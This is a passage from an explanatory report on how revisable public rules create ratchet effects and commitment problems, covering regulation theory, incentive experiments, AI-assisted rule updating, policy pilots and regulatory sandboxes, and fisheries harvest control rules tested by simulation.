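The proof compares each firm with the firms closest to it in cost. Let $m$ be the change in a firm's first-year profit for each unit by which it overstates its underlying cost. Overstating also brings one unit of extra profit next year, worth $d$ today, so deterring overstatement requires $m + d \le 0$. But if the scheme penalises overstatement by at least $d$ per unit, a firm that understates its cost gains at least $d$ per unit this year and can quit next year before the harsher terms apply. Deterring understatement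 would require $m \ge 0$, and no scheme meets both conditions, so some firms with different costs will always behave alike. If the range of possible costs is small, the regulator can do no better than a scheme under which many such firms behave alike.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a regulator with full commitment should offer the same scheme in both years and ignore what it learned in the first. Using that information would help the regulator in the second year, but firms would anticipate this, and the regulator would lose more from their response than it gained.

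A longer relationship makes the ratchet effect worse. If the purchases in the example continued for ever at $d = 0.9$, a false reputation for high cost would be worth 36 to a low-cost firm instead of 3.6. Gerardi and Maestri analysed such a relationship between an employer and a worker whose cost is high or low. When both are fairly impatient, the employer can learn the worker's type within a limited number of periods by offering different contracts. When both are very patient, the employer either offers everyone the same contract for ever and learns nothing, or offers terms that drive the high-cost worker away at once. If a high-cost worker would bring a profit of 3 per period and a known low-cost worker 5, the employer drives the high-cost worker away when the chance of low cost exceeds 60%.

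That result assumes that a worker who refuses an offer never returns. If the employer can make new offers after a refusal, patient parties can get close to the outcome under full commitment, because a worker can hold out for better terms. Having many agents can also help. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024), everyone can see when a promise is broken, and no agent reveals anything after that. With patient players, either all the agents reveal themselves, one after another, or none does. The best contracts reward an agent strongly at first and less over time. A tax authority that deals with thousands of firms is closer to this model than to a regulator with a single supplier, provided that firms can tell when the authority has broken its word.

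### Controlling what the rule maker learns

When a designer can fully commit to a rule, the revelation principle simplifies the search for the best one. Under this theorem, any outcome that a complicated scheme can achieve is also achievable with a simple one, in which people report their private information and have no reason to lie. The designer can therefore consider only these simple schemes. Without commitment the principle fails, because the designer can later use an honest report against the person who made it.

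Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who can commit to this year's terms but not to next year's. In their mechanisms, people report truthfully, but the designer does not see the reports. The mechanism turns each report into an outcome and a public message that states, as a probability, what the designer should now believe about the person. They proved that mechanisms of this form can reproduce anything a designer with limited commitment could achieve by other means. The search for the best mechanism can therefore be limited to those in which people are willing to take part and tell the truth, the beliefs follow from the rules of probability, and the designer will want to carry out its later choices when the time comes.

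The procurement example shows why the precision of the message matters. Suppose the regulator values a unit at 16 and considers the two costs equally likely. A price of 8 gives it a certain surplus of 8, while a price of 4 gives it 12 if the firm has a low cost and nothing otherwise, so it will cut the price only if it thinks a low cost is more than two-thirds likely. Now suppose a low-cost report produces the message "60%" six times in ten and "40%" otherwise, and a high-cost report produces them with the odds reversed. The regulator learns something useful for planning, but next year's price stays at 8, and a low-cost firm loses nothing by being honest. If the messages were "80%" and "20%", the regulator would cut the price after receiving "80%".

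This only works if the regulator cannot look up the original report. Doval and Skreta assume that the designer obeys the current mechanism, which in a government agency would mean keeping raw data from the officials who set next year's terms. The agency could also collect less data. In an article from Columbia Business School, Doval points out that a flat tax of $100 per person reveals almost nothing about incomes, while a proportional tax reveals a lot, and suggests that the best policy may lie in between.

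### Taxing capital that already exists

Taxes on capital create a similar problem without any hidden information. Suppose an investor can spend 100 on a machine that will bring in 130 next year, and the government promises to tax the profit of 30 at 20%. The investor would keep 124 and the government would collect 6. But once the machine exists, the government could impose a levy of 60. The machine would keep running, whereas raising 60 from wages would discourage work, so even a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare has a reason to break its promise.

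An investor who foresees the levy expects to keep only 70 and does not buy the machine, so the government collects nothing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today stops being the best once people have acted on it. Even a moderate risk of the levy is enough to deter the purchase. If the investor could earn 10% elsewhere, the machine is not worth buying if the chance of the levy exceeds 26%.

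Hidden information and past investment often occur together, because a profitable factory reveals its owner's skill and is also hard to move. Much of the research on taxes that governments would not want to change later leaves out this combination. Doval and Skreta note that this research assumes private information does not persist from one period to the next, which removes the ratchet effect.

### Evidence from experiments

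Charness and colleagues tested the ratchet effect with students in France. Some played talented workers, who could produce high or low output in two stages, and others played firms, which charged workers a fee for using their equipment. In the first stage, a talented worker earned 35 for high output and 22.5 for low output, but high output revealed the worker's talent. In the second stage, the worker could earn 70 if the firm charged a low fee and 34 if it charged a high one. Revealing talent therefore brought a total of 69, compared with 92.5 for hiding it successfully.

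Talented workers hid their ability by choosing low output in 171 of 280 cases (61%), compared with about 4% when the game had only one stage. Their caution was justified, because firms charged the high fee after 98 of 106 high outputs.

Competition nearly removed the effect. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers chose high output in all 180 cases. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers did so in 145 of 164 cases. Few taxpayers or benefit claimants can move to another government, so the version without competition is a better guide to most public rules. Multinational companies are a partial exception.

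In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) paid participants to stuff envelopes for two ten-minute periods, starting at 20 cents per envelope. Participants with a guaranteed rate completed an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period. Those who knew that completing more than 29 would halve their rate in the second period averaged 29.4. The share who stopped at 29 or fewer was 24% in the first group and 71% in the second.

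In another version, the rate fell only if at least four people in a group of seven produced more than 29. Average output was 33.5, not significantly below the guaranteed-rate group, because each person could work at full speed and hope the others would hold back. After three minutes of group discussion, average output fell to 31.7.

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) ran the test at a tree-planting company. The planters, who did not know they were in an experiment, normally received a fixed rate of 16 cents a tree. On two blocks of land, their manager instead promised to raise the rate if average output in the first few days was lower than on a similar block. After adjusting for weather, output was 19% lower without a fixed rate. It fell by 15% on a short job. On a longer one, where a higher rate would have lasted for more days, the unadjusted average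 fell by 32%, from 1,821 trees a day to 1,245. The crews had only 15 and 8 planters, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the theory predicts a larger response on the longer job, as the study found.

The largest experiments found that employees barely reduced their effort when working faster would raise their later targets. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, worked with a warehouse company that randomly assigned 1,294 new employees to two bonus schemes, one of which raised targets in this way. Effort was only 0.1% lower under that scheme, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas fully rational employees would have reduced it by at least 5.5%. A second trial, with 1,447 employees over ten months, found a 1% reduction.

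Effort had risen by 12.5% when the company first added bonuses to hourly pay, so the employees did care about money. But most of them had not noticed that their present speed affected their future targets. In a follow-up experiment online, 19% of participants mentioned this connection when the scheme was complex and 44% when it was simple, and the simple scheme produced a much stronger response. By contrast, the tree planters' manager had told them exactly how low output would benefit them. Whether a revisable rule produces a ratchet effect seems to depend heavily on whether people understand how their behaviour will change it.

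### Rules that an AI retunes often

None of these experiments involved an AI system that kept adjusting a public rule, so the consequences have to be inferred. They depend heavily on whose data the system uses. If it resets an income tax schedule from the combined returns of millions of people, no single taxpayer can affect next year's rates, so nobody has a reason to earn less to influence them. If it sets a price for each supplier, a quota for each vessel or a work requirement for each claimant from that party's own record, each party has a strong incentive to hide information. Capital is at risk in both cases, because a new tax schedule can hurt investors even if they had no influence over it.

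Frequent revision gives suppliers more reason to hide low costs. A supplier that reveals a low cost at the start of a two-year contract keeps its profit for twelve months if the rule is revised yearly, but for only one month if it is revised monthly. A payment large enough to make up for the other 23 months of lost profit would also attract high-cost suppliers, who could take it and leave.

The data then become misleading. Doval gives the example of an auction system that sets minimum prices from past bids. High bids lead to higher minimum prices, so bidders start to bid less than they otherwise would. A system that took these bids at face value would underestimate the goods' value, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Waiting for behaviour to settle improved results in the simulation by Karten and colleagues, but it would not help here because bidders would settle into bidding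 low. Even whether a seller profits from changing prices over time can depend on whether it can commit to future prices, according to *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021).

Complexity might keep the ratchet effect small. Abeler and colleagues found that workers who scored well on a test of careful reasoning responded more strongly to the hidden incentive, and a large company with paid advisers would presumably notice it too. Honesty would then mainly disadvantage people who did not realise what their data would be used for. In the warehouse, confusion raised efficiency and may even have benefited workers. But a public agency normally has to explain its rules, and a clear explanation would bring back the incentive to hide information.

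An AI planner trained to maximise welfare over many years might learn not to exploit what people reveal about their ability. People would still need a reason to believe this, and they cannot get one by inspecting a neural network. A published update formula would be more convincing, especially if it responds only to things that no individual controls, such as average prices. Indexation therefore keeps a rule up to date without causing a ratchet effect.

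### Remedies and their limits

Fixed revision dates let people keep the benefit of what they reveal for a known period. Suppose a supplier can spend 10 to reduce its yearly cost from 8 to 4. If the regulator resets the price every year, the supplier would gain only 4 from the investment, so it does not invest. If the price stays fixed for five years, the supplier would gain up to 20, so it invests. But with two years left before the next revision, the gain would be only 8, so the supplier will postpone the investment until after that revision.

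A fixed term also prevents the regulator from correcting its mistakes. If it set the price too high at the start, it has to go on overpaying until the term ends. An exception for design errors is hard to apply because a high profit may mean either that the regulator misjudged the cost or that the supplier worked hard to reduce it. If the regulator alone decides which it was, suppliers will expect it to find errors wherever profits are high.

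Limits on data address this more directly. An agency could base revisions on the results of a whole group, as in one version of the envelope experiment, and keep individual records only to apply the current rule. This works best in large groups whose members cannot coordinate. The tree planters' new rate also depended on the group's output, but the crews were small and their members could talk to one another, and output still fell. Fishers in a port with eight boats would probably behave like the planters. Group results can also hide a fault that affects few people, and the agency needs individual records to find and repay them. It could allow the records to be used for repayment but not for setting new terms, although a later government could remove that restriction while the data still exist.

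Protecting people who relied on the old rule reduces what they could lose when it is revised. A legislature might apply a higher capital tax only to machines bought after the announcement, or a regulator might let existing suppliers keep their price and use what it has learned to set terms for new ones. Laffont and Tirole mention earlier work in which the regulator has to treat the firm fairly in the second period and the firm cannot leave. Firms can reveal their costs under those conditions. This arrangement may suit a utility with a long licence, but it would be harsh to impose on a worker or a claimant.

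Letting people keep the terms of an old rule means that a faulty rule survives for everyone it already covers. Congress protected older workers in this way, which created the notch in US pensions. Generous protection also encourages people to rush to qualify before the cut-off date. When correcting a design error, a legislature might protect past payments and investments that people cannot undo, but not the expectation of receiving the same excess for ever.

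Letting a different body amend the rule helps only if that body has less to gain from breaking promises. A finance ministry that needs revenue will be tempted to tax existing capital, whoever runs it. Laffont and Tirole use a change of administration to explain why commitment fails, since today's government cannot bind the next. A more promising arrangement would let one agency hold individual data and apply the rule, while another amends it and sees only summaries, much like the messages in Doval and Skreta's mechanism. Repairs would be slower, because the agency that first sees unusual cases could not amend the rule on its own. The legislature could still take back the power or open the records, but only in public, where other taxpayers and suppliers would see the broken promise and could decide what to reveal in future.

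## Pilots, experimentation clauses and regulatory sandboxes

A government can make later revision cheaper by first applying a new rule to a small group and telling them when the trial will end. People are less likely to buy a machine or retire early because of a rule they know is provisional, so fewer will need compensation if it proves faulty. An error that overpays each person by €50 a month for two years costs €2.4 million in a trial of 2,000 people, compared with €240 million if the rule applies to 200,000.

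A pilot applies a new rule to some people or places while the old rule continues for everyone else. An experimentation clause lets an authority depart from existing law for a limited time. In a regulatory sandbox, chosen firms test products under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed.

A pilot tests the rule itself, whereas a sandbox mainly tests products, and the regulator learns about its rules indirectly. An experimentation clause gives legal permission for a pilot that might otherwise be illegal. Menhard (2026), in *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, gives the example of a German agency that wants to use AI to check whether applications are complete. Without a general permission to experiment, the agency needs a clause in the relevant statute before it can try this. These terms are used loosely in practice. Hessen's *Abschlussbericht KI-Reallabor* (2026),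 a German state government report, notes that Germans use *Reallabor* ("real-world laboratory") both for sandboxes under EU law and for centres that only promote innovation.

### A staged adoption step by step

Suppose a benefit falls by 60 cents for every euro a claimant earns, and an AI planner recommends 40 cents instead. The agency wants to know whether claimants would work more.

It begins by choosing who gets the new rule, preferably by drawing lots among everyone the rule would eventually cover. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

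$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth finding and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's outcomes differ. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$. If the standard deviation is 100 days of work a year and the agency wants to detect a difference as small as 10 days, it needs 1,600 people in each group.

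Assigning whole municipalities takes many more people than assigning individuals, because residents of one town share the same employers. With 100 claimants per municipality and 5% of the variation lying between municipalities, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. The agency would need about 95 municipalities in each group. It could pair municipalities with similar unemployment, for instance, and draw lots within each pair.

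The comparison group stays on the old rule, which the agency should not change until the trial ends. Otherwise it will be comparing two new rules.

A stopping rule specifies what would end the trial early, such as more than 2% of claimants receiving less than the law guarantees, and who checks for it. Repeated checks raise the risk of false alarms. If the agency checks the results five times, using the usual 5% significance test each time, it has a 14% chance of finding an effect when there is none. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%. For serious harm, the agency might prefer the looser test, since stopping a harmless trial usually does less damage than continuing a harmful one. The stopping rule should also cover legality, since Robodebt went through a pilot phase and still became a national scheme despite being unlawful.

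The end date needs a default outcome, preferably a return to the old formula, so that supporters of the new one have to make their case.

The agency should publish its criteria for adopting, extending, amending or withdrawing the rule before it sees any results. For example, it might adopt the new rate if claimants work at least 10 more days, and extend the trial only if the estimate is too imprecise to tell. If the agency amends the rule, the trial's result may no longer apply. This matters more with an AI planner, which can generate variants with little effort. If an agency tries 20 useless variants and tests each at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. If the planner would normally keep changing the rates, the agency can either freeze the schedule for the trial or test the whole updating procedure.

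### Finland's basic income experiment

Finland ran a randomized trial of a benefit rule in 2017 and 2018. The social insurance agency, Kela, randomly selected 2,000 people receiving minimum unemployment benefits and paid them a basic income of €560 a month instead. Participation was compulsory, which prevented self-selection. More than 170,000 other recipients formed the comparison group.

The payment was about as large as the old benefit, but people kept it when they found work. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) report in *Removing Welfare Traps* that this lowered the participation tax rate for full-time work by 23 percentage points. That rate is the share of gross pay a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits by taking a job, so a participant who took a job paying €2,000 a month kept €460 a month more than under the old benefit. Days in employment did not change significantly in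 the first year.

A small trial can miss a real effect, but this one had 2,000 recipients and a large comparison group, enough to detect a difference of about six days if the standard deviation is again 100. The second-year result is harder to interpret. Recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but in January 2018 the government tightened the conditions for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group more.

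The VATT Institute for Economic Research's *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment* also describes the improvement in participants' incentives as larger than any realistic nationwide policy could provide. One reason is that nobody's taxes rose to pay for the trial. This strengthens the negative result, because if a 23-point cut barely changed employment among these claimants in a year, a smaller cut would probably not do much either. But the trial included only unemployed people, so it could not measure whether workers who received a national basic income would reduce their hours.

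### Favourable sites in China

Few governments choose pilot sites at random. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied China's policy experiments since 1980 and found that most took place in favourable locations. An earlier version of the paper put the share at more than 80%, judged by local economic development, and attributed much of this bias to misaligned incentives.

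Local politicians also tried harder during experiments. Those with more to gain from promotion increased fiscal support for the policy, but this extra support was absent when the policy went national, according to the Cato Institute's research summary, *Policy Experimentation in China*. Wang and Yang conclude that the central government did not fully account for either distortion when it interpreted the results, and that national policy suffered.

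The two distortions add together. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 10% in rich counties and 2% in poor ones, and 30% of people live in rich counties. A trial held only in rich counties would show a 10% gain, while the national gain would be 4.4%. If extra local spending produced three of the ten percentage points, the national gain would be only 3.5%.

Reweighting the results can correct for the choice of sites if the trial included some poor counties, but it can correct for extra effort only if someone records that effort. A ministry could fix each site's budget and staffing at a level it could afford everywhere, and audit both. An AI system trained on Chinese trial data without records of effort would recommend policies that work well in rich counties with ambitious officials, even if the dataset were larger.

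A ministry could reasonably start in capable places, since it may first want to know whether a policy can work at all. Failure under good conditions is a strong reason to drop the policy, as with the Finnish incentives. Success there is much weaker evidence for adopting it everywhere, so the ministry would first need a further trial in ordinary places.

### The UK financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries have followed. Firms enter in successive groups, and *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used this staggered timing to estimate the effects of entry. Capital raised increased by 15% after entry, and the probability of raising any capital increased by 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

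The regulator chooses which firms enter the sandbox, so a simple comparison with firms outside it would mix the sandbox's effect with differences in firm quality. The staggered timing of entry reduces this problem, though a firm might still enter just as its prospects are improving.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that benefits spread beyond the firms in the sandbox rather than coming at their competitors' expense.

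*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that access to capital was one of the sandbox's main objectives. Funding is therefore a fair measure of the sandbox's success, but a poor guide to whether the regulator should relax its rules for everyone. That decision depends on what happened to customers, and investors may value a firm more highly because a regulator is watching it. A similar mistake with an economic rule would be to judge a new fishing quota formula by the profits of the boats that volunteered to try it.

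### Legal permission to experiment

Pilots treat people in the same position differently, which can breach the principle of equality before the law. To address this, France added Article 37-1 to its constitution in 2003, allowing laws and regulations to contain experimental provisions for a limited purpose and time. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2004 that parliament may depart from equality for such experiments if it defines their purpose and conditions precisely enough. Article 72 lets local authorities depart, on a trial basis, from national rules that govern their own powers. Since a 2021 reform, these local trials can be extended, adopted nationwide, abandoned or made permanent in only some of the places.

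Germany has had experimentation clauses in individual statutes since the 1960s. On 25 June 2026 the Bundestag passed a general experimentation clause, set out in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland durch Erprobungsfreiräume* (2026). The law needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, which had until 25 September to decide. Whether it consented is unconfirmed.

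Under the general clause, a public body may apply to depart from federal rules on procedure, form and the powers of agencies, but not from substantive law or tax duties. A German agency could therefore use it to try a faster way of processing claims, but a trial of a new benefit formula would need its own law. An approval lasts up to four years and can be extended once, by up to four more. The authority that granted it can revoke it after hearing the applicant.

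The responsible ministry has six months after a trial to review whether the law should change. Unless the applicant obtains an extension, the old procedure returns before that review is finished, even if the new one worked. For trials under the separate clauses in individual statutes, however, a request for an extension counts as approved after one month without a decision, unless the statute provides otherwise. An overworked authority could prolong a trial by doing nothing, although the law allows extensions only for trials that have proved successful.

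Menhard objects that the law weakens the separation of powers, requires no scientific evaluation and does not oblige agencies to document their trials publicly. The ban on departing from substantive law removes much of the first concern, since no ministry can use the general clause to change what people owe or receive. The other two objections are largely right. An agency must publish the scope of a trial before it starts, but not its results, and the ministry in charge of the rule conducts the review. The same law provides for a scientific evaluation of trials of a digital identity wallet, so its drafters could have required one for all trials.

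Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, reports that Germany's federal and state digital ministers have approved a three-year laboratory, "Law as Code", which will test from early 2027 whether machine-readable laws can simplify and automate administration.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by a year, as part of the digital omnibus amendments. A firm or agency that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others, and the authority can stop a test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. An agency could use such a sandbox to test software that assesses benefit claims, but it would still have to pay every claimant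 what existing law prescribes, so it could not use the sandbox to pilot a new formula.

### Why a good trial can still mislead

A small trial does not change the market around it. If 2,000 people search harder for work, they may take jobs that others would have had, and employers have no reason to change the wages they offer. If a whole country searches harder, the effects on other job seekers and on wages could both be large.

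Researchers can detect some of a pilot's wider effects by varying the share of people who take part. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested job-search help for young graduates in 235 areas of France, varying the share of eligible graduates offered help in each area from none to all. Part of the gain came at the expense of job seekers who received no help. A trial that only compared individuals within an area would have counted those losses as a benefit of the programme. Assigning treatment by area requires a larger sample, however. Even trials covering whole towns cannot show how national taxes or exchange rates would respond, so governments have to rely on models or simulation testing for those effects.

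Participants also know that the trial will end, which can bias the results in either direction. Suppose a trial lets claimants keep more of their earnings for two years. Someone who can choose when to work will work during those years and rest later, so the trial exaggerates the effect of a permanent change. Someone who would need three years of training to get a better job will not start the training, so the trial understates the effect.

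The best remedy is to promise different lengths of time to different groups. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised some villages monthly payments for 12 years and others the same payments for two. After two years both groups had received equal amounts, but people with the longer promise had created more businesses. A government would find this harder, because it has to honour the long promise even if the rule turns out badly, and participants have to believe it will keep that promise. The problem also matters less for some rules than for others. A fisher can decide each week whether to throw small fish overboard, so a one-season trial reveals a lot about this gaming. It reveals almost nothing about whether anyone will buy a larger boat.

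When there are few participants, they may behave well only to win a favourable permanent rule, much as the Chinese politicians did. Selecting participants at random from a large population removes most of this incentive.

### Why trials are hard to end

A trial can become the first stage of a launch before its results are known. The people who gain from it and the staff who run it will defend it, and politicians may have promised success before it began. In 2007 France began a three-year trial of an earnings top-up for benefit claimants, the *revenu de solidarité active*, in 34 departments. Parliament adopted the top-up nationwide in December 2008, five months before the evaluators' final report appeared.

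Long extensions have a similar effect. If the German law comes into force, authorities will be able to extend a trial under an individual statute's clause twice, each time by the clause's original period, so a four-year trial could last twelve years. By then firms would have invested on the assumption that the exemption was permanent, and ending it would hurt them as much as repealing an ordinary law would.

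Finland's basic income trial shows that withdrawal is possible. It attracted worldwide attention, but the payments stopped on schedule at the end of 2018. The law had set the end date, there were few recipients, and they could return to an unemployment benefit of about the same size. Keeping the scheme would have required a new law. Participants' resistance to ending a trial is therefore a weaker objection to trials that lapse by default than to those that continue by default. Such resistance may also be a sign that the rule works, although participants would defend an overpayment just as firmly.

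When a trial ends, a government can ease the change by paying participants the higher of the old and new amounts for some months. If it announces this guarantee beforehand, the trial also tests the guarantee's effects, and participants may take risks they would avoid under the permanent rule.

The comparison group also makes the new rule easier to reverse. As long as some people remain on the old rule, the agency has to maintain the old software and keep staff who understand it, so it can move everyone back within weeks. Once the new rule covers the whole country, the agency loses that capacity unless it pays to preserve it. Leaving a few randomly chosen districts on the old rule for another year would preserve it at modest cost and show whether the gains last, though people in those districts would wait longer for any improvement.

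## Fisheries harvest rules tested by simulation

A fisheries commission cannot easily pilot a catch rule. Southern bluefin tuna, for example, form a single stock that ranges across several oceans, and overfishing can take decades to undo. Since the 1980s, scientists have therefore tested catch rules on simulated stocks before managers adopt them. Several commissions have also specified, alongside the rule, when they may depart from it and when they must review it.

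### How a harvest control rule works

A harvest control rule is a formula that turns information about a fish stock into a fishing rate or catch limit. Suppose the target fishing rate is 0.2, meaning that boats take 20% of the stock each year. The rate starts to fall when the stock drops below a trigger of 40% of its unfished size, and reaches zero at a lower limit of 20%. Between those two points, a stock at a share $b$ of its unfished size has a fishing rate of

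$$F = 0.2 \times \frac{b-0.2}{0.4-0.2}$$

A stock at 30% is halfway between the limit and the trigger, so the rate is 0.1. If the unfished stock was 500,000 tonnes, the present stock is 150,000 tonnes and the catch limit is 15,000. At 40%, the catch limit would have been 40,000 tonnes. A stock that is a quarter smaller therefore has a catch limit almost two-thirds smaller, which gives the fish a chance to recover without anyone having to vote for the cut.

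The same steepness magnifies errors in the stock estimate. If scientists overestimate this stock by 20%, they will put it at 36% of its unfished size. The formula then gives a rate of 0.16 and a limit of 28,800 tonnes, nearly twice the correct limit, even though the formula is sound.

### Testing the whole loop

Management strategy evaluation tests a complete decision rule by simulation across many possible states of the world before anyone adopts it. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) did this for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which it manages as an eastern and a western stock.

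Managers first agree on objectives they can measure in a simulation. ICCAT (2023) asks for at least a 60% chance that each stock is neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing, and at most a 15% chance that it falls below a danger level at any point in years 11 to 30. Catches should be as high as possible within those bounds, and a catch limit should not rise by more than 20% or fall by more than 35% from one three-year period to the next.

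Scientists then build operating models, which are simulations that each represent one plausible account of the fish and the fishery. The models differ in their assumptions about things that are uncertain, such as how many young fish a given number of adults will produce. ICCAT used 48 models and ran each one 48 times for every candidate rule, testing each rule in 2,304 simulations of 30 years.

In each run, the computer tracks the true number of fish but gives the candidate rule only imperfect survey and catch data. The rule produces a catch limit, simulated boats fish, the stock grows or shrinks, and the cycle repeats. Testing the whole cycle exposes errors that build on one another. It also accounts for delay. For example, a limit that scientists calculate in 2025 and that applies until the end of 2028 will by then depend on data at least three years old.

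Scientists often tune the candidate rules to the same level of safety so they can compare catches fairly. Small differences matter to managers. ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2* (2026) describes a March 2026 meeting where the chair warned scientists that a 65% result would disappoint people who had asked for 60%, because the extra safety means a lower catch.

For each side of the Atlantic, the rule that ICCAT chose in November 2022 combines five indices of abundance, such as larval surveys and catch rates, averages them over three years, and sets the catch in proportion to the average. If the average drops below a threshold, the rule also lowers the proportion. It does not estimate the size of the stock. A rule of this kind, with its data and calculations fixed in advance, is called a management procedure.

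The designers also used simulation to adjust details of the rule. An earlier version produced a steep drop in the typical western limit during the 2030s, so they tripled the weight of three western indices to avoid it. Reading the formula would not have revealed the drop. How well the change works depends on the accuracy of the models that predicted the drop.

Because of late bargaining, managers may adopt a different rule from the one scientists tested. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that countries in the eastern Pacific adopted a harvest strategy for Pacific bluefin in September 2026, after ten years of research and mediation. The strategy automatically cuts catches if the stock declines. According to a report from WCPFC, the commission for the western and central Pacific, scientists planned to rerun the simulations after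 the procedure was adopted to evaluate it fully. The draft raised the cap on changes in the catch limit for 2027 and 2028 only. WCPFC meeting notes record that the Pew Charitable Trusts urged members not to allow such ad hoc changes again.

### Exceptional circumstances

Simulations cover only the scenarios their designers included. Management procedures therefore come with "exceptional circumstances" provisions, which specify what happens when conditions fall outside the tested range. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets out its provisions in *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* and warns that they are not a means of "tinkering" with the catch limit.

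| | Southern bluefin | Atlantic bluefin |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly checks | Data inputs, fish biology, fishing operations, total catch | Ten abundance indices, fish biology, fishing patterns, total catch |
| Signs of trouble | An index outside the simulations' 95% range, missing data, important new knowledge | A combined index outside the 95% range; three indices missing in one year, or two for two years running; catch 20% or more above the procedure's limit |
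| Who decides | Scientists advise, the commission acts | Scientists advise, the commission acts |
| Possible actions | Keep the limit, collect more data, change the limit, develop a new procedure | Keep or change the limit, adjust the procedure, develop a new one |
| Review of the procedure | Every six years | By 2028, then every six years |

Under both provisions, a warning leads to an inquiry rather than automatic suspension of the procedure, because an index can fall outside its expected range by chance. ICCAT checks two combined indices each year. Even if the models were exactly right, each index would fall outside its 95% range one year in twenty. Over six years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46% if the readings were independent. In 2012 an aerial survey found so few young southern bluefin that the result was on the border of the range tested in simulations. The scientists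 advised keeping the catch limit, because the procedure had coped with poor years for young fish in those simulations, and asked for more analysis.

The southern bluefin provisions also restrict the direction of any change. If the concern is that the catch limit is too high, managers should treat the procedure's figure as a maximum. An urgent stock assessment then determines how far below that figure to set the limit.

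ICCAT added a default that lowers the limit by 10% the following year if scientists advise action because a stock is declining and the managers cannot agree on what to do. Members who oppose a cut cannot keep the existing limit by prolonging the negotiations. But the default applies only after the scientists have given that advice, so a disagreement among them can still leave the limit unchanged. Fiscal escape clauses similarly depend on who has to confirm the emergency.

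### The whaling commission's unused procedure

The method grew largely out of whaling. In the 1970s the International Whaling Commission adopted catch rules that depended on each stock's productivity, which scientists could not estimate reliably. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, and its scientists set out to design a rule that would work with poor data.

Scientists tested five candidate rules for setting whaling catch limits in simulations lasting 100 years. Some runs assumed that surveys were biased, that past catches were larger than the records showed, or that the ocean's capacity to support whales would halve. The chosen rule, which became the core of the Revised Management Procedure, needs only past catches and survey estimates of abundance. It allows no catch if the estimated stock is below 54% of its unexploited size, and it sets lower limits when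 surveys are less precise. If nobody completes a new survey for eight years, the limit starts to fall towards zero, whereas under many rules a lack of data leaves the old limit in force. Whalers who want to continue therefore have a reason to support surveys.

The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial catches, because members could not agree on inspection and many oppose whaling under any rule, an objection that simulation could not resolve. Norway, which objected to the moratorium, uses the formula for its own minke whale hunt. It has lowered the long-run target from 72% of the unexploited stock to 60%, which permits larger catches. The new target is within the range whose effects on whales and catches the scientists had simulated, but the change shows how much a government can alter a tested rule through a single parameter.

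### Southern bluefin tuna

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) had selected a management procedure by 2005, but reviews the next year found evidence that longline catches had exceeded the reported figures for many years. The commission shelved the procedure because scientists had fitted their simulations to those figures. The simulations had allowed for uncertain biology but not for such large errors in the catch record.

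In 2011, with the stock at roughly 5% of its unfished level, the commission adopted the Bali Procedure, which relied on longline catch rates and an aerial survey of young fish. When the survey ended, the scientists treated the loss of this input as an exceptional circumstance and developed a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which was adopted in 2019. It keeps the catch rates and adds two genetic methods. In gene tagging, scientists take tissue from young fish, release them, and look for the same DNA in later catches. In the close-kin method, they look for parents, offspring and half-siblings among the sampled fish, since relatives turn up less often in a large population.

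The global limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026. The 2025 calculation added 3,000 tonnes, the largest change the procedure permits. That year's checks found two problems with the inputs. CCSBT (2025) identified exceptional circumstances because of changes to the gene-tagging programme and doubts about its future, but agreed to run the procedure anyway. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025), a paper submitted to the scientific committee, reported that the latest catch rate was on the outer edge of the range in the 2019 tests. Japanese longliners were fishing in fewer areas, so the catch-rate index depended more on assumptions about unfished areas. The longliners also seemed to be keeping or targeting more small fish. The paper judged the risk to the stock low but the effect on the recommended limit high.

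In 2026 the committee concluded that the newest catch rate counted as exceptional circumstances but left its advice unchanged. The commission set the limit at 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. According to CCSBT, the stock has reached 28% of its initial reproductive capacity, up from 23% in the 2023 assessment, and should reach the 30% target by 2028 instead of 2035.

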